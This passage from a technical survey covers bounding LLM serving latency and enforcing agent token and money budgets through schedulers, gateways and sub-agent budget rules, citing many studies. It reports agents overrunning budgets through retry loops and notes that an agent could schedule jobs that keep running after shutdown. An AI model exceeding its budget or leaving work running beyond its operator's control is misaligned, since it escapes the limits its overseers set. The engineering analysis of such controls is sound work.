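For CodeLlama-34B on one A100 GPU, c is 11.28 milliseconds, a is 35.47 milliseconds and b₀ is 128 tokens. A step with up to 128 tokens therefore takes 46.75 milliseconds, and a step with 512 tokens takes 153.16 milliseconds. On four GPUs, the 512-token step takes 41.72 milliseconds.

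The next table applies these figures to a call with a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an output cap of 1,000 tokens. It leaves out the wait Q. On the busy server, every step contains 512 tokens, and at least 256 of them go to this call while the server reads the call's prompt.

| Server | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU, no other calls | 2.5 s | 46.7 s | 49.2 s |
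| One GPU, every step full | 4.9 s | 153.0 s | 157.9 s |
| Four GPUs, every step full | 1.3 s | 41.7 s | 43.0 s |

Generating output takes nearly all of the time, so the output cap affects the total far more than the prompt length does. Lowering the cap to 500 tokens cuts the second total to 81 seconds.

These totals depend on the step-time formula, which closely fits measurements but is not a proven maximum. The formula becomes less accurate when conversations are very long, so an operator who wants a real bound has to limit conversation length as well as the tokens in each step.

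It is unclear how much one agent's long conversation slows the others in its batch. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (Yao and Zhou, 2026) assumes that the longest conversation largely determines how long each batch step takes. But Verma found that adding eight long requests to 40 short ones slowed the short ones by only 2% to 7% at the median. Those long requests had just 800 tokens each, though, and agents' conversations can be many times longer.

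The output cap is the most reliable term in the formula because the server enforces it, but a cap that is too low makes the call useless. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text counts towards the cap even if the user never sees it. When Verma gave Qwen3-8B a cap of 256 tokens on maths problems with reasoning switched on, the model used all of them for reasoning and wrote no answer. An agent that receives a truncated tool call will probably try again, and each retry can take the full worst-case time.

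A hard cap on output tokens is needed even when the model is asked to be brief. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model asked to stay within 128 tokens wrote four times as many as it did under a hard cutoff. A model trained to respect length limits kept to them much better.

The wait Q is the hardest term to bound. Verma sent 16 requests a second to two models, changing only the maximum number of tokens per step. Raising this limit from 512 to 2,048 cut the average time to the first token from 103 to 72 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the same change increased that time from 4.5 to 9.4 seconds, although the time between later tokens hardly changed. Q has no upper limit unless the server refuses calls it cannot start in time.

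A server can also run out of memory partway through a call. It may then discard the call's KV cache and rebuild it later, which adds steps that the formula leaves out. To prevent this, the server has to reserve room for P + D tokens before it starts the call. On an H100 running Qwen3-14B, Verma's server had room for 245,088 tokens, enough for 26 calls of the size in the table. Most calls would finish well below the cap, so much of the reserved space would stay empty.

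### What exclusive windows would cost

If an operator gives each agent the whole server in one-second windows, a response that takes 1.83 seconds when it runs alone on Verma's server needs two windows. The formula from the ARINC 653 schedule then gives the longest time the response can take to finish. The table compares that limit with the latency Verma measured when the same number of requests ran in one batch.

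| Agents | Latency in a shared batch | Longest time in exclusive windows | Total output, shared batch | Total output, exclusive windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.92 s | 15.8 s | 947 tokens/s | 140 tokens/s |
| 32 | 2.13 s | 63.8 s | 3,377 tokens/s | 140 tokens/s |
| 128 | 2.82 s | 255.8 s | 10,230 tokens/s | 140 tokens/s |

The shared-batch latencies were measured in a test in which all the requests arrived together, so they are not worst cases. With 128 agents, each gets about 80 tokens a second in the shared batch and 1.1 in exclusive windows, a difference that the test conditions are less likely to explain.

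Windows would waste less if each agent could fill its own batch, and some can. *Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that split a long document into parts and send the model a separate request for each part. An operator could also give each window to a group of agents, such as one department's, and batch requests within the group. The schedule would then protect the groups from each other, but would not protect agents in the same group from one another.

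Memory is another problem, because an agent's KV cache stays on the GPU after its window closes. Verma's server has space for 245,088 tokens, which is enough for seven agents at 32,768 tokens each. To serve an eighth, the server must either discard a cache and read that conversation again later, or move the cache to the machine's main memory. At the 20 gigabytes a second used in the earlier PCIe example, moving one agent's 5.4 GB cache takes 0.27 seconds. Moving one cache out and another in takes 0.54 seconds, which is more than half of a one-second window but about 5% of a ten-second window.

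Real transfers can be much slower. Verma also tried reading prompts on one GPU and writing answers on another in the same machine, which meant passing every KV cache through main memory. Thirty short requests had not finished after more than six minutes, while an ordinary server completed the same load in seconds. The software that moved the caches probably caused much of the delay, so the result applies more to particular setups than to the hardware in general.

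Exclusive windows make more sense on a GPU that hosts several different models, since requests to different models can't share a batch anyway. Zhao and Georgantas (2026) studied such GPUs in *Strait*, using conventional neural networks. Running the models' batches one after another makes latency fairly predictable but can leave the GPU underused. Running them at the same time keeps it busier, but in one case an image-recognition network took more than 3.6 times as long as it did alone.

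### Dividing the server without windows

The simplest alternative is a separate server for each agent. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) does roughly this, running Llama 3 models on a dedicated GPU for a system that advises a driver. It sets each model's deadline to the longest of 300 measured response times: 186 milliseconds for the 1-billion-parameter model, 250 for the 8-billion one and 613 for the 70-billion one. A separate handler deals with late responses.

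The handler is necessary because a call can take longer than the measured maximum. If call times are independent and follow the same distribution, the next call has a 1 in 301 chance of taking longer than every one of the previous 300. The chance that at least one of the next 300 calls does so is one half, and an agent might make that many calls in a single task. A dedicated server also sits idle while its agent runs tools.

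A design closer to ARINC 653 would reserve some of the tokens in every step for each agent. With a limit of 512 tokens per step, eight agents could have 64 each. The example call would then need 128 steps for reading and 999 for writing, so on one GPU it would finish within 173 seconds once the server had started it, compared with 158 seconds in the earlier table. The agents would still share batches. The popular servers vLLM and SGLang already limit the total tokens and the number of requests in each step, but a limit for each agent would require changes to their schedulers.

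An agent writing a single answer uses only one of its 64 tokens per step. The server can lend the other 63 to other agents without lengthening any agent's worst-case time, because the 173-second figure is already calculated with every step full. Rushby's strict standard for partitioning does not allow this. To meet it, the server would have to make every step last 153 milliseconds, even when there was little to process.

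Fair queueing divides the server by how much service each agent has already received. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) presents the Virtual Token Counter, which works as follows:

1. The server keeps a counter for each client and adds 1 for every token it reads and 2 for every token it writes.
2. When there is room in the batch, it takes the next request from the waiting client with the lowest counter.
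3. When a client returns after a quiet period, the server raises its counter to the level of the other waiting clients, so that it can't save up unused service.

Whenever two clients both have requests waiting, the difference in the service they receive stays below a fixed limit, however long this lasts. For the common case in which writing dominates, the limit is

2 × w × M

where w is the weight of a written token and M is the number of tokens that fit in the server's memory. The main test server held 10,000 tokens, so with a weight of 2 the limit is 40,000 units, equivalent to 20,000 written tokens. No scheduler that always fills the available memory and never interrupts a running request can guarantee a difference of less than half that.

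The method also bounds how long a client with no other requests must wait for the server to start on its next one. With n clients, and a server that always delivers at least r units of service a second, the wait is at most

2 × (n − 1) × w × M / r

With ten clients on the same test server and 2,000 units a second, this is 180 seconds, which is long but doesn't depend on how many requests the other clients send. In one experiment, the response time for a client sending 30 requests a minute barely changed while another client's requests rose past half of the server's capacity.

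| Design | What each agent gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A server per agent | The whole server at any time | Very expensive, and idle while tools run |
| Exclusive windows | The whole server at fixed times | Loses most of the benefit of batching |
| Fixed tokens in each step | A minimum rate of progress once a call has started | The server must limit how many agents it admits and reserve memory for each |
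| Fair queueing | Roughly equal service among waiting agents, and a bound on the wait to start | The bound can be minutes, and each share shrinks as agents join |

A fixed number of tokens per step seems best for an agent with a deadline, such as one that monitors other agents. Fair queueing is probably enough for ordinary agents, since it stops one agent from crowding out the rest and wastes little capacity.

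### What counts as a fair share

Equal numbers of tokens can require very different amounts of work, as *Equinox* (2025) points out. Yang and colleagues instead measure how much memory a request uses and for how long. A request with a prompt of p tokens and an answer of d tokens costs about

p × d + d²/2

A request that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 100 comes to 105,000 units. One that reads 100 and writes 1,000 comes to 600,000, almost six times as much, although both have 1,100 tokens. The Virtual Token Counter would count the second request as only 1.75 times as large as the first.

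Their scheduler, Justitia, also changes the order of work. It predicts the total resources each agent will use, calculates the order in which the agents would finish if they shared the server equally, and gives priority to the one that would finish first. In a test with two agents, the average completion time fell from 210 to 166 seconds and neither agent finished later. With 300 agents, the average was 57.5% lower than with the Virtual Token Counter. About 8% of the agents finished later than under that method, by up to 26%.

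Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how much later any agent can finish than it would under ideal equal sharing. The limit depends on the longest single request and the largest agent, but not on the number of competing agents. The proof uses each agent's actual resource use, which a real server has to predict. When the predictions were wrong by a factor of up to three, the average completion time rose by 9.5%.

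Justitia estimates an agent's resource use from 100 earlier runs of the same type of agent, which suits agents that repeat a set procedure. Zheng and colleagues' measurements showed that coding agents are harder to predict.

Fairness guarantees also weaken as a service adds servers. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) extends fair queueing to several servers, with a scheduler that sends requests to servers that already hold part of their prompt in the KV cache. The scheduler limits how much more service one waiting client can receive than another, but this limit grows in proportion to the number of servers.

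### How much work a server can accept

Fair sharing can't help when agents send more work than the server can do. Dai and colleagues calculate this limit. If a step can hold at most B tokens and a full step takes t seconds, no schedule can process more than B/t tokens a second. With B set to 1,024, CodeLlama-34B on one A100 can process about 3,470 tokens a second. In one of their tests, requests averaged 129 tokens of prompt and 112 of answer, so the server could handle at most 14.4 requests a second.

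A scheduler provably reaches this maximum if it does not keep passing over old requests for newer ones and is "work-conserving", meaning that it fills every step whenever enough work is waiting. Two older schedulers, FasterTransformer and the original version of vLLM, are not work-conserving because they never combine reading and writing in one step. At 14 requests a second, their queues kept growing. Current versions of vLLM can combine reading and writing.

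Exclusive windows are not work-conserving, because a window stays empty when its owner has no requests. They therefore give up maximum throughput even if each agent could fill a batch. Maximum throughput, however, does not limit how long a particular call will wait. The theorem guarantees that the queue won't grow forever, but the queue can still become very long for a while.

The result also holds when agents' work passes through several servers, as long as it never goes back from a later server to an earlier one. This covers agents that split a task among several servers and wait for all the answers, as well as agents that call the same server repeatedly.

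Servers that send work to each other in both directions can fail even when each has enough capacity. Dai and colleagues simulated a shop with two model servers. Product searches began with a short task on server 1 and continued with a long one on server 2, while customer complaints went the other way. Each server gave priority to the long tasks. While server 1 worked on complaints, searches piled up there and server 2 ran short of work. When the backlog of searches reached server 2, it held up the complaints there, and server 1 ran short of work in turn. The queues grew without limit, although the load was only 90% of capacity. Giving priority to the short tasks prevented this growth.

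Fixed shares should also prevent this failure. If each server reserved enough capacity for searches and for complaints separately, neither could block the other. Here, something like time partitioning could increase the amount of work done.

Memory sets a separate limit on the rate of calls a server can handle. Dong and Cao (2026), in *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees*, measure a call's load almost as Yang and colleagues do, by adding up the memory it uses in every step. If the average load times the number of calls arriving per step exceeds the size of the KV cache, latency grows without bound under any schedule.

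For example, a call with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer uses about 1.13 million units. If each step takes 30 milliseconds, a cache of 245,088 tokens can sustain at most 7.3 such calls a second. If the answers double to 1,000 tokens, the limit falls to 3.3. Agents that start to write longer reasoning can therefore overload a server without making more calls.

Even below this limit, a burst of new calls can fill the memory later, as their answers grow. Dong and Cao avoid this by starting calls only at a steady rate, slightly above the average rate at which they arrive. They prove that the system stays stable if the lengths of the answers are known and the cache is large enough for that rate. If the lengths are unknown, memory can still overflow, though the expected number of overflows falls rapidly as the cache grows. When it does overflow, their method removes the newest calls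 and restarts them later, so individual calls still have no firm deadline.

### When predictions of length are wrong

Many schedulers predict how long each answer will be. They can avoid running out of memory by assuming the longest likely answer, but *Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) finds that this becomes very wasteful when the predictions are vague. The paper's alternative starts from the shortest likely answer and raises the estimate as the model writes. If memory runs out, the scheduler can cancel a call and restart it from the beginning.

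*Competitive Non-Clairvoyant KV-Cache Scheduling for LLM Inference* (2026) presents a scheduling method that needs no predictions. For a fixed set of waiting calls, it keeps latency within 61.92 times the best possible, or within 32 times if memory is large. This is the first guarantee of its kind that does not worsen as the problem grows, but it is far too loose to use as a deadline.

Yao and Zhou address the slowdown that they expect from long conversations. Their scheduler batches requests together only if the requests have made similar progress. If the request lengths are known, it achieves at least three-quarters of the best throughput possible under that rule. A version for uncertain lengths has a weaker guarantee, which declines as the length predictions get worse.

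The choice of schedule may matter more than better predictions. *DriftSched* (Palaniappan, 2026) compared rough word counts with exact token counts and corrected both as answers came in. Switching from first-come-first-served to shortest-job-first had a larger effect, cutting median latency by about 42% and 99th-percentile latency by about 16%. But shortest-job-first can leave a long job waiting forever if short ones keep arriving, as Yang and colleagues showed with a large agent among many small ones.

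An operator should therefore use predictions only to improve average speed. A worst-case bound has to be based on the output cap, which holds even when the predictions are wrong.

### Predictable timing and predictable output

Some processors, the best known being Groq's language processing units, remove most of the uncertainty about how long a step takes. A compiler decides before the program runs exactly when each instruction will execute and when each piece of data will move. The chips avoid hardware whose timing depends on what has run before, such as ordinary caches. The compiler's schedule is like an ARINC 653 schedule for individual clock cycles, and it lets engineers calculate the step time t instead of measuring it.

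It does not make the whole call predictable, because the number of tokens the model writes still varies, up to the cap, and calls still have to queue. Memory is also a constraint. Groq's first-generation chips each have about 230 megabytes of on-chip memory, so a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, needs more than 300 chips just to hold its weights.

Batch-invariant kernels make the output predictable instead. *CoRun* (2026) defines a batch-invariant kernel as one that gives a request the same output regardless of what else is in the batch and the request's position in it. Ordinary servers don't guarantee this, because the batch affects the order in which numbers are added, and rounding can make the total differ slightly when the order changes. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues found that changing only the load on a server changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 maths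 problems.

A neighbour's activity can therefore change what an agent does as well as how fast it does it. A small difference in one answer can lead to a different tool call, and everything after that may differ. Batch invariance meets the part of Rushby's standard that concerns behaviour, but a batch-invariant server can still be slow when it is busy.

Until recently, reproducible output was also slow to generate. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the built-in reproducible modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the ordinary versions. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request out of 11 needed reproducible output, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56%. One agent's request for reproducibility could therefore slow down every other agent on the server.

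Newer methods slow the server much less. Detent keeps most of the fast kernels but stops the server from choosing between them according to the batch, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as an ordinary server. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch instead and adds 5.4% to 6.9% to latency. With slowdowns this small, an operator could run all agents this way and replay a suspicious run exactly, provided that the server also makes the same random choices and the tools return the same results.

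## Limiting tokens and money at a gateway

An operator who uses another company's model server can control which calls reach it, but not how it schedules its GPUs or batches requests. Time windows on the agent's own machine barely limit these calls. If sending a request takes 100 microseconds, an agent can send 20 in a 2-millisecond window. If each takes 49 seconds to process, as the earlier call to CodeLlama-34B did on an otherwise idle GPU, the server needs over 16 minutes to handle them one at a time. The server keeps working after the window closes, and the provider charges for the work.

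A gateway can check each call before sending it, but nobody knows what a call will cost until the model finishes answering. The gateway therefore has to plan for the most the call could cost.

### Reserving the most a call can cost

The usual method works like the hold a hotel places on a guest's credit card. For each call, the gateway goes through these steps:

1. It counts the tokens in the prompt and works out the most the call can cost, using the provider's prices and the cap on the answer's length.
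2. It checks whether the budget can cover this amount on top of everything already spent or reserved. If not, it refuses the call.
3. Otherwise it reserves the amount and sends the call.
4. When the answer arrives, it replaces the reservation with the actual cost.

The condition in step 2 is

B + R + e ≤ L

where B is the amount spent so far, R is the total reserved for calls still running, e is the most the new call can cost and L is the limit. Syed and Silaghi (2026), in *Pollard*, show that spending can exceed the limit only by as much as individual calls exceed their reservations. If no call costs more than its reservation, the limit holds.

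Suppose the budget is $0.50 and the model costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Each answer can have up to 4,000 tokens but uses 1,000. The prompt grows by 20,000 tokens a round because the agent sends the whole conversation back each time.

| Call | Prompt tokens | Reservation | Spent so far plus reservation | Decision | Actual cost | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
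| 1 | 20,000 | $0.12 | $0.12 | Send | $0.075 | $0.075 |
| 2 | 40,000 | $0.18 | $0.255 | Send | $0.135 | $0.21 |
| 3 | 60,000 | $0.24 | $0.45 | Send | $0.195 | $0.405 |
| 4 | 80,000 | $0.30 | $0.705 | Refuse | None | $0.405 |

The gateway refuses the fourth call, leaving $0.095 in the budget. If the agent condensed its conversation to 10,000 tokens, the gateway would need to reserve only $0.09, so the agent could still write a final answer.

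The token count in step 1 has to be accurate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the common estimate of four characters per token can be 20–40% off for code, structured data or languages other than English. Coding agents send a lot of code and data, so the gateway should count tokens with the model's own tokenizer.

Sometimes a gateway doesn't receive the cost of a call, for instance because the connection broke. The cautious rule is to count the whole reservation as spent. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) applied this rule to 221 calls. The 215 calls with confirmed costs came to $0.12. Reservations for the other six raised the possible total to $0.36, which shows that a few lost responses can use up much of a budget.

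A program could also crash and leave its reservation in place forever, so Syed and Silaghi make reservations expire. But if a reservation expires while its call is still in progress, another call can reserve the same money. Their software therefore keeps renewing the reservation during the call, and their guarantee covers only calls that keep their reservations until they finish. In their tests, none of the 122 groups of such calls exceeded its limit.

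### Checking only after each call

Many tools, like the platform in Avilla's test, add up the cost only after each call returns. In the example, such a tool would record $0.405 after the third call and allow the fourth, bringing the total to $0.66, 32% over budget. If three sub-agents instead each sent a call of that size at the same moment, all three would pass the check and the total would be $1.17.

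Ye and Tan (2026) report an overrun of this kind in *Agent Contracts*, where an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time their software stopped it. *GateTruth* (2026), a study of chip-design benchmarks, describes the same weakness in its own agent loop.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) compared the two approaches on a task that makes an agent retry repeatedly, with a cap of $0.02. Three common tools limited the number of steps or turns, and two more tracked the cost but checked it only after each call. All five exceeded the cap in 30 out of 30 runs. Khan's program, which reserves money before each call, never exceeded it.

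The 30 runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because Khan used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical across runs. Another 160 runs with more varied answers also stayed within budget. A four-line counter using the same cost estimates did as well as Khan's program, so for a single agent the important thing seems to be checking the estimated cost before the call.

### How often agents overspend

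Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending between 2023 and 2026, from 21 open-source agent frameworks and related projects. Khan chose GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars that had either a budget setting or a report of excessive cost, then searched users' problem reports for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". The search produced 167 candidates, of which Khan kept 110: the 63 confirmed cases, 28 gaps that the projects' maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline reports.

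The largest loss was about $2,150. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days. The most common cause among the 110 reports was an agent that kept retrying (27 reports), followed by costs that users could not see properly (22). These counts are rough, because a second person who classified the same reports agreed with Khan only moderately on the causes. The two agreed much better on which reports were confirmed problems.

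The collection can't be used to estimate how common overspending is, because Khan searched for projects and reports that mentioned the problem, and nobody counted the runs that stayed within budget. It also leaves out closed commercial products. As a partial check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without the cost-related search terms and found likely cases in 12. This suggests that the problem is widespread among projects, but it doesn't measure what share of runs go over budget.

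Ye and Tan begin their paper with a much larger loss, in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. Their only source is a 2025 article on the news site Tech Startups, so the story is best treated as an anecdote.

### Sharing a budget between sub-agents

An agent can often start sub-agents and give them parts of its task. If they all spend from one budget, two of them may check it at the same moment and each find enough money for its own calls, even if there isn't enough for both. Eleven of the reports in Khan's collection involved agents that hand out work this way.

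Khan reproduced the problem with three sub-agents that each made one call at the same time. Each call was estimated to cost 31 thousandths of a cent and cost 23.

| How the sub-agents share the budget | Budget | Calls allowed | Total spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
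| Separate budget for each sub-agent | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate budget for each sub-agent | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three sub-agents checked the budget before any of them recorded its spending. The lock makes checking and reserving a single step, so the second sub-agent's check counts the first one's reservation. Two reservations total 62 units, which exceeds the budget of 60, so only one call can run. If the others tried again after it finished, one more would fit, because 23 + 31 = 54.

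The runs were again nearly identical, so the 30 out of 30 result shows how the fault works but is not an estimate of how often it happens. The version without a lock exceeds the budget only when the budget is below 69 units.

Separate budgets avoid the race, but they can be too small to use. With 60 units, each sub-agent gets 20, which is below the 31-unit estimate, so none can make its call. Khan's program is written in Rust, whose compiler can reject code that copies a budget or spends it after giving it away. A correctly locked counter enforces the budget equally well, but the programmer has to remember to lock it.

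Ye and Tan state the general rule for sub-agents' budgets:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

where each b is a sub-agent's budget and B is the parent's. This has the same form as the rule that windows must fit into a major frame. They suggest keeping back 10–15% of the parent's budget for coordination and surprises. With 100,000 tokens, a parent could keep 10,000 and give three sub-agents 30,000 each. If one finishes after using 20,000, its remaining 10,000 go back into the shared reserve.

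Other systems apply the rule in different ways. *L3M* (2026) lends each sub-agent part of its parent's budget, refuses any loan larger than what the parent has left, and returns the loan when the sub-agent retires. *Agent libOS* (2026) counts every use against the sub-agent and all the agents above it, much like the nested processor quotas in Linux.

Small programming errors can break the rule. An early version of the software described in *Concordat* (2026) accepted negative budgets, so a parent with $10 could give a sub-agent minus $5 and end up with $15. The next version fixed this.

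Agents may also have several budgets, such as tokens, dollars and emails. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) requires a sub-agent to stay within each of its parent's limits. The sub-agent cannot exchange unused dollars for more emails unless someone has authorised a conversion.

### What Agent Contracts limits

The sub-agent rule is part of a broader framework that Ye and Tan call an agent contract. A contract specifies an agent's inputs, outputs, permitted tools, resource limits, time limit and conditions for success or stopping. It might allow 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and $5. The time limit runs from when the contract becomes active. The agent has to stop when it reaches any of these limits.

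A separate program checks the limits between actions. It can enforce a limit on the number of rounds exactly, because it counts each round as it starts. But a long model call can run past the token, money or time limit before the next check. Ye and Tan acknowledge this for tokens and say their framework mainly protects against the accumulated cost of many calls.

They tested the framework in four experiments:

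| Experiment | Comparison | Result with contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing code, 70 problems | At most 50,000 tokens and 3 rounds, against no token limit and up to 6 rounds | 90% fewer tokens on average, with 525 times less variance; success fell from 60.0% to 52.9% |
| Research by three agents, 50 topics | Separate budgets and tool limits, against none | No budgets added up to more than the parent's; one agent exceeded its own |
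| Logic puzzles, 50 problems | Three contracts with different time limits and amounts of reasoning | Success rose from 70% in the fastest mode to 86% in the slowest |
| Crisis messages, 24 scenarios | Quality targets and a limit on rounds, against neither | 23% fewer tokens, with similar quality |

The token cap probably explains little of the 90% saving in the coding experiment. Agents with contracts used 3,461 tokens on average, far below their 50,000-token limit, while agents without contracts used 34,606. More likely explanations are that the agents with contracts had half as many rounds available and received regular updates on their budget. They solved 37 of the 70 problems, compared with 42 for the agents without contracts. This difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real drop in problems solved.

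The agent that used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 was in the research experiment. The rule for sub-agents therefore held for the budgets that the system assigned, but not for the tokens that the agents used. If three sub-agents shared 100,000 tokens equally and each overran by the same 40%, they would use 140,000. A system that reserves tokens before each call would prevent this as long as its estimates were high enough.

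In the puzzle experiment, the fastest mode allowed 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, while the slowest allowed 90 seconds and a moderate amount. The fastest mode failed on 30% of the puzzles and ran out of time on 26%, so time limits may account for most of its failures. A tight latency limit can reduce accuracy considerably even when the average response time is short (6.9 seconds here).

In the crisis experiment, an agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything, while the agent with a contract finished the same task. This is only one case, but it illustrates how a limit on rounds can make an agent more useful as well as cheaper.

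### When estimates are too high or too low

A reservation has to cover the worst case, so it is usually larger than the actual cost. Khan says the standard method reserves four to six times the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times but the median was 2.5, so a typical call ties up less money than Khan's range suggests.

Other calls cannot use the unspent money until the call that reserved it finishes. With a $1 budget and calls that cost 2 cents each, exact reservations would allow 50 calls at once, while reservations six times too large would allow only 8. High estimates also make the gateway refuse calls that the remaining budget could have covered. In one of Khan's tests with a $0.05 cap, the program completed 22 tasks and refused the other 18 after spending just over $0.04.

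Better estimates reduce the waste. A method that learns from earlier calls brought the median estimate down to 2.1 times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens brought it close to the actual cost, but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. For an agent that makes hundreds of short calls, that delay could matter more than the money.

Estimates that are too low are more serious because they let an agent exceed its limit. Khan identifies hidden reasoning as the main case and reports that providers bill for reasoning tokens, which the cap on visible output does not cover. A response can use 5 to 50 times as many reasoning tokens as visible ones.

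If the third call in the earlier example also used 20,000 reasoning tokens outside the cap, they would cost another $0.30 and bring the call to $0.495, against a reservation of $0.24. Total spending would reach $0.705, which is 41% over the limit, even though the gateway had followed every step correctly.

Whether this can happen depends on the provider's rules. If the output cap includes reasoning tokens, as it does on the model server in Verma's tests, the reservation still covers the whole call. If it doesn't, the operator needs a separate limit on reasoning tokens, which some providers offer. At the prices in the example, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens would add about 1.5 cents to each reservation.

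### Comparison with a partition schedule

A gateway budget and an ARINC 653 schedule both divide a limited resource in advance and enforce the division from outside the program. They differ in most other respects:

| | ARINC 653 window | Reservation at a gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | The operating system, using a hardware timer | A program between the agent and the provider |
| Unit | Milliseconds of processor time | Tokens or dollars |
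| When it acts | During use, by interrupting the program | Before use, by refusing the call |
| What happens to an unused share | It stays idle | It returns to the budget when the call ends |
| What the agent is sure to get | Processor time in every cycle | Permission to spend, but no promise of an answer |
| What the operator must trust | The processor, the operating system and the schedule | The gateway and its records, the estimates, and the provider's caps, prices and usage reports |

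A window also recurs in every cycle, while a budget usually covers a whole task or day. An agent stuck in a loop could spend its daily budget in a few minutes and have nothing left for useful work. Hourly budgets would limit the damage, but an agent might then have to pause mid-task until the next hour.

A gateway relies on the provider to report usage accurately, a weakness that a partition schedule does not have. If the provider reports too little usage, the gateway's records show more money left than there is. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions at each level of under-reporting. When the provider reported half of the true cost, 666 sessions went over budget. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 did, by an average of 138%. Comparing the records with the actual bill after every three calls reduced this to 593 sessions and an average overrun of 23%.

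A budget also fails if calls can bypass the gateway. Syed and Silaghi's software, for example, covers only the model calls that a programmer has wrapped in it. It is safer to keep the provider's access key in the gateway, so that the agent can't pay for calls any other way. Khan recommends the provider's own spending limits as an additional barrier. A program on the operator's side can't bypass these limits, but they usually apply to a whole account and can't divide money between agents or cover several providers.

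### Telling an agent its budget

Agents in Ye and Tan's coding experiment received updates, which raises the question of whether telling an agent its budget is enough to keep it within that budget. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units and a choice of 20 tools that cost 5 to 50 units per use. The table shows the share of tasks on which two small OpenAI models went over budget.

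| What the agent received | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| No information about costs | 65.5% | 75.3% |
| Prices and a running total | 32.8% | 12.4% |
| A program that blocked overspending | 0% | 0% |

Showing the agents their budget helped a lot, but they still exceeded it, often because they kept retrying a failed tool. Blocking also raised the share of tasks solved, from 30.9% to between 44.9% and 63.8% for GPT-4.1 mini, depending on the method. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for a task that goes over budget.

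Liu and colleagues' most successful method predicts the agent's remaining steps before allowing a tool call. It divides the price of each tool by its estimated chance of giving a useful result, so a 10-unit tool that works half the time counts as 20 units. If the plan looks too expensive, the agent has to plan again. The method used 1.7 to 2.4 times as many tokens as an agent with no information about costs.

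Training can also make agents more likely to stay within a budget. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, told agents their total and remaining budgets at every turn. Before special training, a model with 9 billion parameters kept to its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. Training that penalised exceeding the budget raised that share considerably, including on unfamiliar tasks and budget sizes, but no version stayed within budget every time.

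Agents generally complied best with the budget when any overspending earned a fixed negative score, even if they had solved the task. But they solved fewer tasks within budget than agents that earned nothing for overspending. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsher penalty made agents hesitant near the limit. The milder penalty may therefore be better if a gateway already enforces the budget.

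Larger models have trouble judging how much they still need to spend. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped recorded runs at different points and asked five leading models of the time to estimate the remaining cost. All five underestimated it more often than they overestimated it in each of four types of task. In runs that eventually failed, the models usually recognised the failure only in the last fifth of the run. Models that solved more tasks were only slightly better at judging whether a task was still achievable.

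These judgements can still save money. Lin and colleagues found that stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs. This also ended some runs that would have succeeded, lowering the success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points.

A larger budget does not necessarily make an agent spend more wisely. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 tasks that called for an expensive research tool. The model used the tool in 0% of tasks when its budget was 202 units, which was too little for the tool, and in only 2.6% when its budget was an ample 644. On other tasks, where cheap evidence was enough, a Gemini model used the expensive tool more often when its budget was larger.

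An operator should enforce the budget at the gateway and also tell the agent how much is left, because a sudden stop can waste the work already done. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many agents used up a budget of 5 million tokens before submitting their work. Some produced much better results when allowed to continue past the limit, although others did poorly for unrelated reasons. The gateway could reduce this waste by reserving enough money for one last short call and telling the agent when only that amount remains.

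## Limiting how often an agent acts

A budget at the gateway limits what an agent spends on model calls, but an inexpensive call can still lead to a harmful action. Limiting processor time helps even less, because sending a command uses almost none.

Counting tool calls comes closer to measuring how often an agent acts, but a single call can start thousands of operations. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues the controls that AI providers offer, reports that Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 model requests in one batch. A limit on calls per minute would count that batch as one call. Anthropic therefore also limits how many requests can wait in the queue.

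A call can also set up work for later. If an agent adds a job to a server's nightly schedule, the gateway counts one action, but the job runs every night, even after the operator has shut the agent down. To limit actions, the gateway has to count operations, so that an email to 1,000 people counts as 1,000 actions. It also has to either refuse requests to schedule work or keep the schedule itself and apply the usual limits each time a job runs.

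### How an aircraft network limits messages

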